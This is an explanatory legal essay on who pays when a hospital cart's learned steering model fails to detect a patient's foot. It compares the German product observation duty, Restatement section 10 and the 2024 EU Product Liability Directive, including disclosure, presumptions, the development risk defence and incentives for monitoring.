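An injured person usually has to prove what went wrong to get compensation, but official records often don't show whether a learned component caused the accident. For example, a hospital cart might break two of a patient's toes because its steering model failed to detect her foot. Who has to pay would depend partly on what the manufacturer, the model supplier and the hospital each did, or should have done, to notice such failures.

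### Court-made duties to watch products after sale

German courts created a duty to monitor products long before products contained learned software. Schwenzer (1987), in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, traces it to a 1940 judgment about taxis. A wholesaler had imported parts from the United States and assembled them into cabs with badly designed brakes. He couldn't have recognised the fault when he sold the cabs, but many complaints followed. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held him liable for a later accident because he hadn't done what he reasonably could once the danger was recognisable.

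The wholesaler had to respond only to what his customers told him. In 1981 the Federal Court of Justice went further in two cases about fungicides to which a fungus had become resistant. It held that manufacturers must watch their products for still unknown harmful properties and follow scientific and technical developments in their field.

German lawyers call a manufacturer's duty to monitor its products after sale the product observation duty. It requires manufacturers to collect and assess complaints (the passive part) and to search for other information, for instance in accident statistics, technical journals and reports about competitors' products (the active part). The effort required depends on the danger. A toaster manufacturer may need little more than a complaints desk, but the manufacturer of a connected cart that works among patients could hardly justify leaving the cart's nightly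 reports unread.

The Honda decision of December 1986 extended the duty to other companies' products. A motorcyclist had died after his Honda, fitted with another company's handlebar fairing, became unstable at high speed. The court required manufacturers to monitor accessories that their product needs, accessories they intended for it, and accessories so widely used that customers can be expected to combine them with it. According to Schwenzer, the court also applied the duty to a foreign manufacturer's German sales company if that company is the manufacturer's only representative in Germany. If many hospitals hang the same brand of specimen box on their carts and the box covers part of the laser scanner, the cart's manufacturer would have to investigate, even though it did not sell the boxes.

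A manufacturer's duty once it finds a danger is more disputed. Schwenzer argued that a warning is enough if nobody could have discovered the danger at the time of sale, because selling the product wasn't wrongful. For faults in design or production she thought a recall could be necessary, because otherwise a firm could save money on production, send out a warning and leave its customers with the repair bill. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice refused to make a manufacturer of electric nursing beds pay for refitting them, because a warning was sufficient there. It did not rule out stronger measures if users are likely to ignore a warning and endanger other people. The dispute matters less for software, since sending a corrected model to 500 carts costs little more than sending it to one.

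In the United States, the best-known statement of the rule is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. It makes sellers liable for harm caused by a failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so under four conditions:

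- It knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning and can assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A manufacturer that knows where each of its carts is can easily find the people to warn. A lawsuit would more likely depend on what the manufacturer should have known. The Restatement's commentary describes constant monitoring as too burdensome for most products, though a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a hidden risk may have to investigate. Courts have traditionally been stricter about prescription drugs and medical devices.

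| Rule | Search for unknown dangers | Response to a danger |
|---|---|---|
| German product observation duty | Yes, in proportion to the danger | Warn, and sometimes do more |
| Restatement, section 10: most products | Only with reasonable grounds for suspicion | Warn if the four conditions hold |
| Restatement, section 10: prescription drugs and medical devices | Yes, through continued testing and monitoring | Warn if the four conditions hold |

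The commentary's view of the burden of monitoring dates from the 1990s, when monitoring a machine usually meant sending someone to inspect it. A manufacturer whose carts send nightly reports can't plausibly claim that reading them is too burdensome. But section 10 gives manufacturers little reason to build carts that send reports. The Restatement also isn't binding, and courts in some states recognise no general duty to warn after the sale.

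### Product liability in the EU from 9 December 2026

Both the German duty and section 10 are based on negligence, so the patient would have to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), she has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. The German duty still applies alongside the directive, which leaves fault-based claims to national law.

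The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 made this date one day earlier, because under the original text neither the new directive nor its 1985 predecessor would have covered a product launched on 9 December. Carts already on the wards stay under the old rules, even if they run for another ten years. Because the directive treats software as a product, a steering model that the supplier first releases in 2027 and sends to an old cart may come under the new rules, but courts will have to decide.

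| Article | Rule | Effect for the hospital cart |
|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Software is a product | The steering model counts as a product as well as a component |
| 4(5) | A manufacturer has control if it authorises changes or can supply updates | A connected cart probably stays within its manufacturer's control for years |
| 7(2)(c) | Courts consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale | Dangerous behaviour that the cart learned in use can make it defective |
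| 7(2)(e) | Courts consider the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control | The day of sale no longer decides what safety people may expect |
| 8(1) and 12(1) | Manufacturers of products and of components can both be liable for the full damage | The patient can claim from the cart's manufacturer, the model supplier or both |
| 9 | A defendant must disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible | The patient can get the manufacturer's logs through the court |
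| 10 | Courts presume a defect or its causal role in certain cases | The patient may not have to explain how the model failed |
| 11(2) | For software under the manufacturer's control, it is no defence that the defect arose after the sale | A faulty update or a missing safety update can make the manufacturer liable |
| 13(1) | A third party's act or omission doesn't reduce liability | The manufacturer can't reduce the patient's claim by blaming the hospital |

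Before this reform, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. If an update six months later made the cart brake too late, that defence might have succeeded. Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect results from something within the manufacturer's control: software, a connected service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification.

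Safety law doesn't clearly oblige a manufacturer to keep correcting a model that fails to detect feet. The rule on missing updates partly fills this gap. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to supply updates either, as one of its recitals confirms, but if the cart becomes unsafe because the manufacturer didn't send a necessary update, the manufacturer may have to compensate anyone the cart injures. The same recital excludes cases in which the owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer supplied. If the hospital left a corrected model uninstalled for months, the patient would have a better claim against the hospital than against the manufacturer.

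A weakness of tying liability to control is that it could tempt manufacturers to give up control. A firm that sold carts it had no way to update would be responsible mainly for defects present at the sale. But the saving would probably be small. Most learned models already have their blind spots when sold, and without updates the manufacturer would have to send technicians to correct every cart, or leave known faults in place and pay for the injuries.

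Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the cart also wrecked an ultrasound machine, the hospital would have to claim under its contract or national law.

Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill as of 4 December.

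A patient injured in a country that is late in implementing the directive can't normally rely on it against a private manufacturer. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim damages from the state for its delay. Even in countries that are on time, courts have to work out when a software fault gives rise to a claim, as Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

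### When could anyone have discovered the risk?

Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence matters most for failures that tests before sale did not reveal.

Suppose the manufacturer sells the cart in February 2027. In September, staff at four hospitals report that carts have nearly hit people beside mirrored doors. The patient's accident happens in March 2028. Under the old directive, only knowledge available in February 2027 counts, so the later reports don't weaken the defence. The new directive also refers to knowledge "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". By September 2027, an engineer could have discovered the fault from the reports, and the manufacturer could still send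 updates.

The article joins the time of sale and the period of control with "or", so a manufacturer might argue that it need only prove that the defect was undiscoverable on the day of sale. That reading would make the reference to control almost pointless for products that manufacturers keep updating after sale. Courts will probably require proof that the defect remained undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer had control.

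Leaving the reports unread wouldn't help the manufacturer, because the test is objective. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the old directive, that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the particular manufacturer knew. The question is whether that knowledge would have enabled someone to find the defect, and the methods for testing a camera model on reflections are well established. That would be the answer if the manufacturer argued that four complaints from hospital wards aren't "scientific and technical knowledge".

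In Germany the defence may fail even without the reports. DGUV's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009) reproduces a Federal Court of Justice judgment about airbags that fired when they shouldn't have. The court held that the defence depends on whether anyone could have recognised the general risk of the chosen design, not the specific fault that caused the harm. Engineers have long known that learned vision models can fail on unfamiliar images, so a manufacturer that didn't know about these doors could still have known about that risk. If courts apply the same reasoning under the new directive, the defence will rarely succeed for learned software.

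Member states may also make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, including Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland has never had this defence and doesn't plan to introduce it, so a Finnish patient could win even if nobody could have found the fault.

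### What the patient has to prove

Proving that a robot was defective and that the defect caused an injury can be hard when the robot relies on learned software. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined what an expert would have to do to prove fault or a defect in cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and educational robots. They found considerable difficulties even if the defendant cooperates and hands over its documentation, training data and logs, and concluded that the law should ease the burden of proof.

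They blame the opacity and unpredictability of learned systems, the ability of some to keep learning, and the fact that such systems find statistical patterns instead of causes. The cart's log may show that the model missed a visible foot, but explaining why is harder. If slightly cropping the image makes the model detect the foot, the expert learns that the model is fragile, but not which of the supplier's decisions made it so.

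Disclosure helps the patient when the manufacturer keeps evidence secret. Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, for example with a medical report and a witness, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. She doesn't need every log the cart ever produced, and she won't get them all, because courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

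National rules will differ in the details. Covington reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for disobeying them.

Article 10 deals with what remains unclear after disclosure. A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it is required to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, as a crushed toe is when a cart can't detect feet.

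A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its connection with the injury, is likely. This presumption fits the findings of Fernández Llorca and colleagues particularly well. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's general ban on stricter or milder national rules. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, for example with a log showing that the patient pushed her foot under a cart that was already braking.

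### The hospital's negligence

The hospital isn't normally liable under the directive, because it neither makes nor sells the cart. The patient would have to claim negligence, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues list careless monitoring, maintenance and operation among the possible faults. In principle, most legal systems hold employers responsible for their staff's carelessness at work.

The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped the patient, because its disclosure rules covered users of high-risk AI systems as well as providers. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness led to the system's harmful output. Without the directive, she has to rely on national rules of evidence against the hospital, and these vary widely.

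A report published by Justiz NRW, the justice administration of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, found the withdrawn proposal's graduated disclosure rules convincing. It objected that the product directive extends disclosure to all products, including those simple enough for an injured person to understand. Legislators adopted the directive's broad rule and dropped the proposal's narrower one. As a result, someone hurt by a badly supervised robot has no right to evidence from its operator equivalent to the right that someone hurt by a kettle has against its manufacturer.

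There is an economic case for treating manufacturers more strictly than operators. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that autonomous systems shift control from owners and users to producers, and that this may justify shifting responsibility too. They add that unpredictable behaviour can justify strict liability for whoever can reduce the risk, as with animal owners.

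The kind of liability also affects which precautions are worth paying for. Under negligence, a firm has a reason to take the precautions that a court can check. A judge can easily see whether a cart has a runtime monitor, but not whether the manufacturer chose its alarm threshold well. Strict liability makes the manufacturer pay for the injuries that a bad threshold fails to prevent, so it has a reason to choose the threshold well even if a judge wouldn't notice the difference.

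In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that strict liability, unlike negligence, also gives people a reason to limit how much they do something risky. A hospital that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so negligence law gives it no reason to consider using 20 carts instead of 40. Under strict liability it would pay for those accidents, which was one attraction of the proposals to make operators strictly liable. But if only the manufacturer paid, the hospital would have less reason to train its staff. Keeping the hospital liable for negligence reduces that problem.

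### Three versions of the same injury

Assume that the accident happens in Germany in 2028, with a cart that reached the market in 2027. The patient was sitting normally and did nothing careless.

**The cart had no monitor.** The manufacturer is probably liable. Driving over a seated patient's foot is likely to count as an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, so the court would presume a defect and the patient wouldn't have to argue about monitors. The missing monitor matters if the manufacturer disputes the malfunction, perhaps by claiming that no cart could have detected a dark shoe in that light. The patient could then argue that people may expect a hospital cart to slow down when its camera images are unfamiliar. The manufacturer would answer that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, which the directive expressly provides. That answer would be weak if most comparable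 carts had monitors.

A cart with no monitor may also have kept no useful log. The 2019 expert group wanted courts to presume what a missing log would have proved, but the directive's presumption applies only when a defendant fails to disclose evidence it has, so it does not help the patient if the manufacturer recorded nothing. She would have to rely on the obvious malfunction or on the rule about excessive difficulties. She could also argue in negligence that a manufacturer breaches its product observation duty if it sells a connected cart without any means of noticing failures.

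The model supplier is also liable if its model was a defective component. It can avoid liability by proving that the cart's design was at fault, for example because the camera was mounted lower than the one the supplier had trained the model for. The hospital is probably not liable if it chose the cart carefully and had heard no complaints.

**The monitor missed the fault.** The manufacturer is probably still liable, because strict liability applies even if the firm took care. Under Article 7(2)(i), courts must also consider the failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". A monitor sold separately by a specialist company fits that description, so that company could be liable alongside the manufacturer. Missing one failure doesn't prove that the monitor was defective, because a monitor that detects 90% of failures misses one in ten even when it works as designed. The patient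 can avoid this question by basing her claim on the model's failure to detect her foot.

The result could differ under negligence. A manufacturer that had tested the monitor, told hospitals its detection rate and compared its alarms with ward reports would have a good defence. In most US states, a patient who challenged the design would have to show that a reasonable alternative, perhaps a scanner at ankle height, would have reduced the risk. The hospital received no alarm and had no other warning, so it is probably not liable in either country.

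**Staff ignored two alarms.** Suppose the cart raised an alarm in the same waiting area on Monday and Wednesday. Each time a porter pressed "continue" without looking, and on Friday the cart hit the patient. The hospital is probably liable in negligence. It could argue that most alarms are false, which would be true if only 1.8% were real, as in the earlier example of a fleet with few failures.

A formula from a 1947 US judgment by Learned Hand is useful for testing this argument. It treats a party as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one real alarm in 200 precedes an injury worth €50,000, and a check would prevent it. The expected harm from ignoring an alarm is then

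0.018 × (1/200) × €50,000 = €4.50

If a check takes a porter two minutes and costs €1, the hospital should carry it out, even though 98% of checks will find nothing. German courts don't usually calculate like this, but they weigh the same factors. A second alarm in the same place is also stronger evidence of a real problem, so the case against the hospital is stronger for Wednesday's alarm than for Monday's.

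The manufacturer usually remains liable to the patient as well, because the porter's failure to act doesn't reduce the patient's claim. She can demand the full sum from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. That share should depend on what the alarm did. If the cart stopped, displayed a clear message and moved again only because the porter overrode it, the manufacturer could argue that the cart was safe when used as instructed and that the hospital alone should pay. If the cart only blinked and drove on, or had raised 50 false alarms that morning, most of the blame belongs to the manufacturer, which could have foreseen that people would stop responding.

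If the cart had injured a nurse at work instead, Germany's statutory accident insurance would pay for her treatment, and she generally couldn't sue the hospital. She could still claim from the manufacturer.

### The incentive not to know

A company lawyer might conclude from the ignored alarms that monitoring creates legal risk. The hospital looks worse than it would have without alarms, and every near miss that a manufacturer records could appear in a lawsuit. Köhler and Schaible (2024) remark that the new disclosure duties remind some people of discovery, the US procedure in which opponents can demand large numbers of internal documents. If records mainly help claimants, a firm might prefer not to keep them.

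The objection can't be dismissed as a mere excuse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a manufacturer without monitoring injures four people a year, each injury is worth €100,000, and 30% of the victims can prove their case. It pays €120,000 a year on average. Monitoring would cost €50,000 and reduce the injuries to one, but the records would enable 80% of victims to win. The total would be €130,000:

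| | Cost of monitoring | Injuries | Share of victims who win | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | €0 | 4 | 30% | €120,000 |
| Monitoring | €50,000 | 1 | 80% | €130,000 |

By not monitoring, the manufacturer saves €10,000, but three more people are injured. Monitoring becomes cheaper once more than 32.5% of victims can win without records. If Article 10's presumptions raised that share to 60%, the manufacturer without monitoring would pay €240,000, much more than it would pay with monitoring. Helping victims who have no evidence therefore also encourages firms to collect it.

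Ignorance is also a poor defence in law. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect it didn't know about, and the development risk defence applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect. Under the German observation duty, failing to monitor a product can itself be a breach. If safety law requires monitoring or logs and the manufacturer omits them, a court may presume a defect, provided the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, expect any breach of the safety requirements for high-risk AI, including those in machinery law, to influence courts' findings on defects.

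Other rules protect firms that act on what they find. The directive prevents a court from treating a product as defective solely because the manufacturer later released an improved version. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. Neither rule keeps the near-miss reports out of court.

DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, complained that the German bill went further on the burden of proof than the directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork. The complaint is about cost, but it suggests that companies expect to need more records under the new law. That is plausible, because manufacturers also need evidence to rebut a presumption. For example, a complete log can show that the cart braked in time or that someone had disabled its scanner.

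The incentive not to know about dangers remains strongest where liability depends on fault. A US jury can add punitive damages if a company knowingly disregarded a danger, as the large award in *Benavides v. Tesla* shows, and unanswered near-miss reports are good evidence that it did. A hospital has a similar incentive because the patient has to prove what the hospital knew or should have known. In both cases, though, the reports hurt the defendant's case most when nobody acted on them. A hospital that receives two alarms, takes the cart off the ward and calls the manufacturer creates a record that helps its defence.
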